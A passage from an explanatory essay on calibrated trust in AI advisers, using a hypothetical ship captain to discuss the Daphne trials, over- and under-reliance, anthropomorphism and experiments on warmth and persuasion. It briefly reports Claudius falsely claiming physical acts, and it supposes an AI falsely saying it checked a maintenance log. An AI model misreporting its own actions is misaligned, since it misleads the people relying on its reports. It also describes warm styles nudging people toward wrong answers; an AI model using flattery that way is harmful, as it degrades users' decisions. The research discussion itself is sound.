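| HERA, working alone | 16, over four missions | 25.95 ± 3.03 |
| HERA, working in groups of four | the same 16 | 30.60 ± 3.14 |

Josan doesn't give the range of the scores, so it's unclear what a score of 31 means. If it is the sum of all 12 ratings, each from 1 to 7, with the unfavourable statements reversed, the range is 12 to 84 and 31 indicates distrust. That would be odd, because more than 70% of the laboratory group called Daphne reliable and trustworthy. If it is the sum of the ratings for the seven favourable statements only, the range is 7 to 49 and 31 is slightly above the middle.

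The trials can't show that crews trust an AI more when they use it together, although the score was higher in groups. In the first HERA mission, crew members worked alone first and then as a group, and the group had more complex faults to solve (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*). The difference could therefore come from working together, the harder problems or the extra time with Daphne. It could also be chance, since the gap of 4.65 points is not much larger than the standard error of either score.

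Even with a known range and a cleaner design, the questionnaire could not show whether the crews' trust was well calibrated. Calibration depends partly on how often the system is wrong, which a trust score doesn't measure. Selva told TWiT that in these trials Daphne "pretty much always provided the right answer". The crews received almost no wrong advice, so nobody could measure how often they would have followed it. A crew member who obeyed Daphne blindly and one who checked every answer could have finished with the same trust score and the same number of faults resolved.

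Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the questionnaire in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* and found that it also skews answers towards favourable ratings.

A later experiment, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), did vary how often Daphne was right. It divided 30 people into three groups and gave them a version of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected people's performance and their confidence in their answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in Daphne. Trust did rise when Daphne explained its recommendations. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a trust score as a measure of a system's reliability.

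Selva gave TWiT a slightly different account. He said that when his team varied Daphne's accuracy in later studies, they could see trust rise and fall as it got answers right or wrong. Both observations may be correct, because people could lose trust after an error and recover it after a few good answers, and a questionnaire at the end of the session would not record most of those changes.

Experimenters can learn more by watching what people do. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which a simulated system classifies satellite data as showing troops or not. The system is right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other, but the experimenters don't tell participants these figures. Participants can accept each classification or review the data behind it. A classification is about twice as likely to be wrong in the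 less reliable condition, so by the rule for checking, a review there is worth about twice as much. Someone with well-calibrated trust should therefore review more often in that condition, regardless of their answers on a questionnaire.

None of the Daphne trials shows what happens when the adviser is also a companion. In the HERA campaign, crews spent 45 days with Daphne as a fault-finding tool, without its natural-language interface. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, report that the team had to abandon that interface, partly because speech recognition worked much worse inside the habitat, probably because of echoes.

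### Rejecting good advice

Warnings about over-reliance can make people forget that rejecting good advice also does harm. Suppose one bad diagnosis frightens the captain into caution. In the next 200 decisions she follows only 8 of the 20 wrong answers, as few as the first officer did. But she doesn't distinguish well between good and bad advice, and she now rejects 27 of the 180 right answers instead of 9. She decides rightly 153 + 12 = 165 times, down from 173. Her over-reliance has fallen from 90% to 40%, while her under-reliance has risen only from 5% to 15%. But right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so each percentage point of under-reliance leads to nine times as many wrong decisions as a point of over-reliance.

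Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called reactions like hers "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own or another person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.

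The two findings are compatible. People may welcome an algorithm's advice before they know its record, then turn against it once they see it make a mistake they would forgive in a colleague. Whether either tendency is over-reliance or under-reliance depends on how good the advice was, since it is sensible to prefer an algorithm that is more accurate.

Under-reliance can also have causes other than a dislike of machines. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists one, people's belief that they can decide well without advice. *Knowing About Knowing* is about the same problem, described in its subtitle as "an illusion of human competence" that can hinder appropriate reliance.

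Something like this may have happened in HERA. Selva recalled that a couple of commercial pilots in the crews were more reluctant than others to use Daphne, and that at least one of them was also the mission commander. He thought they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. Their reluctance was not necessarily under-reliance, even though Daphne was nearly always right, because a pilot who found the correct procedure with the emergency chart lost little by ignoring Daphne. It would have mattered more with a complicated fault that was not on the chart, which is where Selva expects an assistant to be most useful. A ship's captain has the same responsibility and may have the same instinct, so her mistakes may not all come from trusting an assistant too much.

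### Knowing which answers to doubt

If the AI gave an estimate of how likely each answer was to be wrong, the captain could more easily decide when to check. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident.

Here too, she needs more than calibration. In the example of 200 decisions, the AI could attach "90% confident" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, since 180 of them are right, but that wouldn't help her find the 20 wrong ones. If it instead gave 98% confidence to half its answers and 82% to the other half, and was right at those rates, the less confident half would contain 18 of the 20 errors. She could then find most of the errors by checking only those 100 answers.

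Stated confidence did help people in a more recent test of Daphne. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave people some faults that Daphne could diagnose clearly and others that it could diagnose only with uncertainty. In one session Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave a number and a detailed justification. People did markedly worse on the uncertain faults, but the numbers and justifications helped particularly with those. Because Daphne gave the numbers and justifications together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

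The result may not carry over to a conversational AI. Daphne works within a narrow set of known faults, and Selva told TWiT that this helps to control hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. The ship's AI can talk about anything, and it can write "I am 95% sure" because a confident engineer would say that. The captain would need to compare its stated confidence with tested results, as she does with its diagnoses.

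An average error rate for the AI would not help her much either, because AI systems and people tend to fail on different cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises research on diagnosis from medical images that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but worse when the images had atypical features or contained something irrelevant to the disease. Clinicians also performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the benefit of explanations in the Daphne experiments may not generalise.

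If engines are anything like medical images, the captain should be slow to overrule the AI about a faint pattern in months of sensor readings, because it may detect patterns she can't. She has better reason to doubt it when she knows something unusual about her ship, such as a makeshift repair to the engine mounting that nobody logged.

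## Anthropomorphism and over-attribution

To judge which of the AI's answers to doubt, the captain needs some idea of what kind of thing the AI is, and the easiest comparison is a person. A human engineer who talked about bearings as fluently as the AI does would almost certainly understand them, know roughly how sure he was, and remember last week's repair. The captain can't assume any of this about the AI, although some of it may be true.

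Anthropomorphism is the act of ascribing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It differs from the human-like features that designers build into a product. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, separate the two because each can occur without the other. A chatbot can make small talk without convincing anyone that it has a mind, and people see happy or sad faces in car headlights. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a human-like manner leads people to attribute a mind to a product.

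People also use the word "anthropomorphism" for three things: speaking of a machine as if it had a mind, responding to it socially out of habit, and believing that it has a mind. The captain could do the first two every day of the voyage without believing that the machine has a mind.

### Speaking as if the machine had a mind

A captain who tells the first officer, "The AI wants to save fuel, and it thinks the storm will pass south of us," is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. You treat the AI as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would achieve those aims if those beliefs were true.

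Dennett contrasted this intentional stance with two other ways of predicting behaviour. The design stance starts from what something is built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. The physical stance starts from causes such as currents and temperatures. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits in time to reply, but a player who assumes it wants to win can often guess the move.

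While everything works, the intentional stance helps the captain explain why the AI recommends a northerly course and guess what it will recommend if the storm turns. The stance is much less useful when something breaks. If the vibration sensor has come loose, no belief or desire explains the strange diagnosis that follows, and she has to think about cables instead.

People can talk about an AI as if it had a mind without making any error. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an attribution "ironic" if the speaker doesn't mean it literally, as when a reader says what a character in a novel is hoping for. He calls it "unironic" if the speaker would stand by it when asked. He adds that many users of companion apps may be somewhere in between, or may not know whether they mean it.

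### Responding to the machine by habit

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on social responses to computers. Their resulting theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers without believing that computers deserve it. One of the first papers, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), reports that even people who knew computers well applied human rules about praise to them. For example, they judged a computer's praise of another to be friendlier and more valid than its praise of itself.

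The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Students worked through 20 facts about American culture with a computer tutor and then took a test of 12 questions. The computer told all of them that they had got the same eight right, and it praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, some on the same machine and some on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People likewise tend to judge a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for feedback than when a stranger does. The experimenters had avoided obvious human touches, and the computer called itself "this computer", never "I". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes such behaviour as mindless, meaning that people follow a social rule without considering whether it fits.

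Each group had only ten students. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. She concludes that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. That contradicts the original theory, in which experience with a technology does not matter because the response comes from brains that evolved when only living things behaved socially.

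Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people today may assume that all computers share their data. Her two averages both match the higher of the two original ones, as would be expected if they had been. But the match is weak evidence, because Dutch participants in 2022 may have been more generous than Stanford students in 1994.

The captain's AI is also very different from a desktop tutor. It calls itself "I", remembers how the conversation began and replies to what she has just said. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts that the replication failed but expects, though it does not show, that the theory will hold for language models because they are still new and give stronger social cues. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the captain might become less polite to the AI over four months at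 sea. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) hypothesizes instead that the response depends on how closely the system reproduces the signals of a living speaker, regardless of how new it is or what the user knows about it. Macrine suggests that this applies to deeper responses than typing "please", such as feeling reassured when a chatbot "listens".

In *Can computers be teammates?*, another study from the Stanford group, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) examined the effects of dependence on a computer. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a compass, a mirror and two quarts of vodka, by their value for survival in a desert. The students then discussed the items with a computer and ranked them again. Those who had been told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation felt more like its teammates, considered its information better and friendlier, and moved their rankings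 further towards the computer's. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" had no such effect.

The computer gave every student the same information and produced its rankings by rearranging each student's own answers, so the students who moved towards its rankings had no better reason to do so than the others. If the result holds for modern systems, the captain may feel that she and the AI are a team just because they share the outcome of the voyage, even if the AI never makes a friendly remark.

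### Believing that the machine has a mind

Some people mean it literally when they attribute mental states to AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought a lawyer to represent its interests. Shevlin treats this as a fairly clear case of unironic attribution, because Lemoine took risks that nobody takes for a fictional character.

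Surveys find that many people are open to the idea that chatbots are conscious, though the results are hard to interpret. In one that Shevlin describes, people estimated the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and about two-thirds gave an answer above zero. That group would include anyone who answered 1%, and so was almost certain that it has none. In another survey, with more than 3,000 participants across seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious, though for some the belief may have been brief. The chatbot's adaptive behaviour, such as slowly changing its tone or asking questions unprompted, seemed to persuade them more than its statements of empathy.

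The captain's actions may reveal more than her answer to such a question. Saying "good night" to the AI may only be a habit. But if she delays a necessary restart to avoid frightening the AI, she probably believes it can be afraid.

### ELIZA

All three kinds of anthropomorphism appeared with ELIZA, the first famous chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and fitted the rest into a stock reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could pick out "hate" and ask what made them think so. When it found no keyword, it could return to something the person had mentioned earlier.

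Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can ask about basic things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA contained no information about boats, so its users supplied the understanding themselves.

Anyone who explains ELIZA soon says that it "looks for" a keyword, but this is only a figure of speech. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Her request is weak evidence that she believed in ELIZA, although people often cite it as proof. She may have been responding by habit, or she may have typed something personal that she didn't want Weizenbaum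 to read, as someone writing a diary might. Weizenbaum gave better evidence of belief in his 1966 paper, where he reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

Unlike ELIZA, the captain's AI can discuss boats in great detail and is often right. This makes it more useful but also makes the limits of its understanding harder to find.

### Three reasons to see a mind

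In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) identified three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others.

Elicited agent knowledge is what people already know about human beings, which comes readily to mind when they meet something unfamiliar. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples of traits that can trigger it. The captain knows what it is like to worry about an engine. If the AI writes that it has been worried about the bearing, she draws on that experience to understand the sentence, because she has no experience of being a language model. An engineer who has built such models has other ideas to draw on and may anthropomorphise less.

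*Making meaning by seeing human*, a later chapter by one of the three psychologists, describes effectance motivation as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. Attributing a motive to the AI gives the captain an explanation when she has no better one. Suppose the AI has always recommended running the engine at full power and one morning recommends half. She might decide that it has become cautious since the storm. That explanation is satisfying, and it could stop her from finding out that a temperature sensor has failed. If the theory is right, a strange error may strengthen her sense that the AI has a mind, when it should make her suspect a fault.

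The last factor, sociality motivation, is the wish for company. Loneliness could make the captain more inclined to see a mind in the AI, independently of its design.

Chicago Booth also reports that when people in one study considered objects, the brain regions they use to infer other people's mental states were active. Epley said this suggests that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". The finding shows that people use some of the same mental processes for objects and people, but not that they believe the objects have minds. Readers presumably use many of these processes to follow characters they know are fictional.

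All three factors are stronger at sea than in the office where the captain first tried the AI. Her impression of it could change over the voyage while the software stayed the same.

### Agency and experience

People can believe that something has a mind in some ways but not others, and to different degrees. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, God and several adults, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think and plan, including memory and self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear and joy. People gave the robot some agency but very little experience, and the baby some experience but very little agency.

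The two dimensions matter for different moral judgements. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for doing wrong, and the more experience they saw, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, likewise link seeing something as human-like to whether it can influence people, be held responsible for its actions and deserve moral care.

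If the captain credits the AI with too much agency, she may let it take decisions she should make herself, or blame it for a mistake that she or the developer should answer for. If she credits it with too much experience, she may be reluctant to correct it. She can't use these dimensions to work out which judgements are right, because they only describe how people judge minds.

### Six things to attribute to a ship's AI

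Agency and experience are too broad for deciding what to check, so it helps to take particular attributions one at a time.

A record of tested answers on the same task would justify attributing competence to the AI. If the captain instead infers competence from fluent conversation and is wrong, the engine stops.

**Knowledge of its own workings.** When the captain asks why the AI blamed the bearing, its explanation may not match what led to the diagnosis. If the AI names one vibration reading as decisive, she could test this by changing that reading in a copy of the data and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Shevlin describes a failure of self-knowledge that occurred when Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in the company's offices under the name Claudius. Claudius claimed to have visited an address "in person" and planned to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red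 tie. These errors were easy to spot because Claudius had no body. But if the ship's AI falsely says that it has compared the diagnosis with the maintenance log, the captain may believe it and skip the comparison.

**Memory and continuity.** A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Shevlin points out that much of what a model picks up in conversation lasts only as long as that window or, in systems with a memory feature, is tied to a single user's account. The captain can test what the AI remembers by telling it something and asking about it a week later, in a new conversation and from another officer's account. If she mentions a makeshift repair to the engine mounting and assumes the AI will allow for it from then on, the remark may never reach the part of the system that diagnoses faults, in which case the diagnosis won't take the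 repair into account. Underestimating the AI's memory can also hurt her, because it may retain something she told it in confidence and expected it to forget.

A system that cared about the captain would be motivated by what is good for her, and courteous replies are poor evidence of that. Better evidence would come from cases where her comfort and her interests conflict, such as when she asks for reassurance about a decision that was plainly wrong. Even a system that always protected her interests might not care about her. If she assumes that it cares, she may mistake a soothing answer for a carefully considered one.

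**Loyalty** means taking her side when others want something different. To judge whether the AI is loyal, she needs to know whose instructions it follows when the owners, the developer and the captain disagree, and who can read the conversations. She can learn this from contracts and settings, if at all, and not from the AI's manner. If she wrongly assumes it is loyal, she might tell it in confidence that the ship is unfit to sail and later learn that the owners receive a copy of every conversation.

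No agreed test exists for whether an AI model has feelings. Shevlin argues that training on human writing is enough to explain why a model talks about them. A captain who wrongly believes that the model suffers may put its supposed comfort ahead of the crew's safety, for example by leaving a faulty version running.

These attributions can be true or false in almost any combination. An electronic chart plotter can record every voyage exactly without caring about anyone. The ship's dog can feel pain but can't navigate. A harbour pilot may know every rock while secretly working for a rival company. Some people with severe amnesia keep skills they can't remember learning. So when the captain confirms that the AI is competent, she has learnt nothing about its loyalty, and becoming convinced that it feels nothing gives her no reason to doubt its navigation.

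People who wrongly attribute one human trait to an AI probably tend to attribute others too. In humans, fluent speech, memory, feeling and some understanding of the subject usually occur together, so people naturally infer the rest from one of them. Macrine argues that throughout human evolution, sustained and responsive conversation always came from a living body with something at stake. Language models can converse this way without such a body, so conversation is no longer reliable evidence of the other traits.

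### An experiment with machines, tools and companions

People's beliefs about language models can shift even when the models don't change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned people to watch one of three short videos, or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data, but differed in one section. According to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), the machine video showed how a model predicts the next word, the tool video covered uses such as summarising text, and the companion video suggested that models could be social partners, able to connect with people.

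Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups by how the ratings correlated.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

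The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not change the physiological ones. The overall effect remained when the researchers removed the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people were generalizing beyond what they had heard. This supports the idea that errors about different capacities occur together. The video made people slightly less sure that language models have no emotions, but a rating of 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale, so on average they were still far from believing that the models have them.

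However, people who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (averages of 4.77 and 4.31), and the other two groups fell in between. This counts against the second claim in the chain, that attributing a mind leads to trust. But the study measured trust with a single question about output, which may miss the kind of trust that leads someone to confide in a companion.

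Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants, which also measured behaviour. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs. Participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves in the explanation.

People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with no reliable difference between the videos. They agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. The 80% would be a very high rate of over-reliance, but the researchers had chosen questions outside common knowledge and suspect that some people already held the wrong belief. The researchers also didn't ask people for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so the figures may overstate its influence.

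Contradictions in Theta's explanations affected agreement more than the videos did. Agreement was about 85% when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. People who had watched the machine video were also less likely to follow the inconsistent answers. So a reminder of how the system works might make a captain more alert to an answer that contradicts itself, but it wouldn't help her notice a consistent mistake about the bearing.

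Using the system also changed beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave lower ratings than those who rated them before (5.41 compared with 5.83). The tool group showed the same pattern. A few minutes with a flawed system may correct some of the impression that a video creates. Theta answered factual questions and did not make small talk, so a long voyage with a conversational AI could have a different effect. The experiment also varied only a narrator's description of language models and did not vary the models' behavior.

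### Whether "over-attribution" assumes the answer

Someone could object that calling these beliefs over-attribution assumes that AI systems have no minds. Shevlin describes researchers as deeply divided on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their internal states are really about anything.

Over-attribution means crediting a system with more than the evidence supports, so even a true belief can be an over-attribution. If the captain concludes that the AI feels sorry for her because it typed "I'm sorry", she has over-attributed even if science later shows that she was right, because the typed words are weak evidence of feeling.

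Under-attribution is also an error, and the term "over-attribution" is fair only if people judge both by the same standard. A captain who dismisses an AI adviser as "just autocomplete" may ignore a correct warning about the engine. If an AI could suffer, a person who refused to consider the possibility might harm it without noticing.

Shevlin asks whether language models have states such as beliefs and desires, and whether users are right to speak as if the models do. He leaves consciousness aside and sorts the possible positions into three frameworks.

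On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both questions is no. A common argument for this view is that a language model only predicts the next word, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. Shevlin replies, drawing on the cognitive scientist David Marr, that one system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A scientist can explain the captain's sense of cold by its purpose, by how her nervous system compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves that carry those signals. None of these explanations makes the others false. If a description of the mechanism ruled out beliefs, a complete account of the captain's brain would show that she has none either.

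Shevlin acknowledges that this reply defeats the argument but not the whole view. Some philosophers hold that a state can be about a bearing only if it has the right causal connection to bearings, or only if it belongs to a conscious being. Language models might not meet these conditions, however well they talk.

He also thinks the appeal to mechanism is partly right. Some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on how a state comes about. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotating objects. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of it. Nausea is also deep, and pain and emotion may be. Belief is comparatively "shallow", since we often ascribe it from stable behaviour. On this account, the captain has more justification for saying that the AI believes the bearing is worn than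 for saying that it is anxious about it.

The "mere roleplay" view adapts a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. Users may treat the AI as a character and predict what the character will do, as long as they remember that it is fiction. This view easily accommodates Claudius, the AI shopkeeper that said it would wear a blazer, since a fictional character can wear one. Shevlin's first objection is that people will struggle to remember that the character is fictional, because some companion products are designed to erode that awareness. His second is that a character normally has an actor or author whose real intentions explain why it makes sense. If there is nobody behind the AI, something else has to explain why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well.

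A defender of roleplay can answer that the training text explains the model's behaviour. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can be readable even though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, whose tone and personality shifted, but not current assistants, which keep a stable character, take in new information and act on it. This seems a good reason to think that something in the system keeps track of the information, though it doesn't settle whether to call that a belief.

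Shevlin leans towards the third framework, "minimal cognitive agents", in which language models may have belief-like and desire-like states to some degree, and perhaps little else. Dennett's theory supports this view most directly. He held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably explains what it does, because the stance then picks out a real pattern in its behaviour. Someone who agrees with him can't sharply distinguish between usefully describing an AI as having beliefs and believing that it has them.

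Critics can reply that this is too generous, since the stance also works for chess computers. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" are all about one game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to guide action. Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor object more strongly that beliefs require a particular internal structure, so a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none. Shevlin accepts that language models may fail such tests, but suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence. Some human states already fit this picture. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often don't connect this idea to the rest of what they believe.

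Attributing desires to an AI is harder to defend than attributing beliefs. Macrine describes language models as highly intelligent systems that generate no goals of their own, and contrasts them with a tiny worm that has goals but very little intelligence. If that is right, the ship's AI may have something like a belief about the storm, but its "wish" to save fuel comes entirely from its training and instructions. Shevlin could still call this wish a minimal desire, because it helps predict what the AI will do.

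The captain doesn't need to choose a framework before deciding whether to open the engine. She can test the AI's competence, memory and self-knowledge under all three, and she can learn much of what she needs to know about its loyalty from the settings and contracts. The dispute matters more for questions of care and feeling. On these, Shevlin suggests developers could reasonably design models not to claim mental states they plausibly lack. The ship's AI could then write "I think the bearing is worn", but not "I was frightened when the engine stopped".

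## Whether a human-like manner makes people follow advice

The developers of the ship's AI can choose how it reports a suspect bearing. It could display "Bearing wear probable", or it could greet the captain by name, tell her that the vibration has been on its mind all night and add that the bearing looks worn. The advice is the same either way. If the popular worry is right, she will follow the friendlier version more readily because it makes her see the AI as having a mind, which makes her trust it.

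To test the effect of a human-like manner, some researchers ask people how much they trust an AI adviser, while others observe whether people follow its advice. The two methods often produce different results.

### Seeing a mind in ChatGPT and taking its advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used both methods on the same people. They preregistered their methods and main analyses before collecting data. In July and August 2024 they recruited American adults in proportions that matched the census for age and gender, and they analysed the answers of the 410 who remained after exclusions.

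Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed a choice presented as ChatGPT's, and the participant could switch to it. These choices came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, so the researchers could control how good the advice was. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own (63%).

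The advice conflicted with the participant's answer on 39% of the 40 questions, and people changed their answer in 58% of these conflicts. Each question had only two options, so either the participant or the adviser was right in every conflict. Because they were equally accurate overall, each was right in about half the conflicts, and choosing between them by coin toss would have been just as accurate. The switching left the participants' accuracy at 63%.

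Participants also did not become warier during the task. They switched in 57% of conflicts in the first half and 60% in the second, and those who happened to get a more accurate adviser did not follow it more. But they had little chance to learn, because the only feedback they got was on whether they had remembered ChatGPT's choice.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's mind, some before the task and some after it. On a scale of consciousness from 1 to 100, 43% gave ChatGPT a 1, meaning that it clearly has no conscious experiences, and half the sample chose 6 or less. They then rated it on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and hope. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

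People who considered ChatGPT more conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, too weak to establish that they took less. But the researchers calculated that the data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

Attributing intelligence to ChatGPT, by contrast, was strongly associated with taking its advice. Attributing experience to it had a weak negative association with doing so once the researchers controlled for attributed intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts.

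Asking these people only about trust would have led to a different conclusion. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. For stated trust on the population questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

Stated trust correlated with taking advice, at 0.41 for general trust and 0.58 for trust on the population questions. These correlations are too weak to imply that people who attribute more consciousness to an AI also take more of its advice, even if they trust it more. A correlation of 0.41 leaves about five-sixths of the variation in advice-taking unexplained, so people can differ a good deal in stated trust without differing in their decisions.

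### What a comparison between people cannot show

Colombatto and colleagues compared people who held different beliefs about ChatGPT. They didn't change ChatGPT's manner or anyone's beliefs, so the correlations can't show that seeing intelligence in an AI makes people follow its advice. People who already like taking advice from ChatGPT may rate it as intelligent for that reason.

People who see consciousness in a chatbot may also differ from others in age, personality or experience with technology. In this sample, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika and Character AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, while frequent users of assistants such as Siri took more. Perhaps people who use chatbots for company don't turn to them for facts such as population figures, or perhaps the two groups differed from the start. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with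 the idea that using chatbots for company makes people more likely to believe their factual claims.

Opposite effects could also cancel out. Consciousness ratings rose with how much experience and intelligence people attributed to the AI. If seeing intelligence makes people follow advice and seeing feelings makes them hesitate, the correlation between consciousness ratings and following advice could be near zero even though both effects are real.

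Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test by randomly assigning people to their videos. The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings but didn't make people more likely to follow the fictitious model's answers. This could be because beliefs about minds don't affect reliance, or because the two increases offset each other.

To find out what the captain would do with a warmer or a plainer AI, researchers have to vary its manner.

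### Warmth

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, with links to sources, and three of its six answers were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins (correct) or Asian elephants (incorrect).

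The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral chatbot or a warm one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. The researchers conclude that a warm style subconsciously nudges people towards accepting wrong answers, but the evidence for that is thin. The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did the result for all the answers together. Warmth may therefore make people slightly more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The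 effect could also be due to chance, given the number of tests.

Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked the chatbot's answers or how often they ended up right. People can agree with more wrong answers without becoming less accurate, because each question had three wrong options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. Those who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere.

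The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment on a question with no right or wrong answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a flood barrier planned for a fictional city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant, and then decided again. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared points with everyone.

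Some participants got a neutral assistant and others a warm one, which greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. The assistant also either did or did not explain its points through the person's work, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation. Across the four resulting versions, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, which was 54% to 60% of those who had first approved it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed these decisions.

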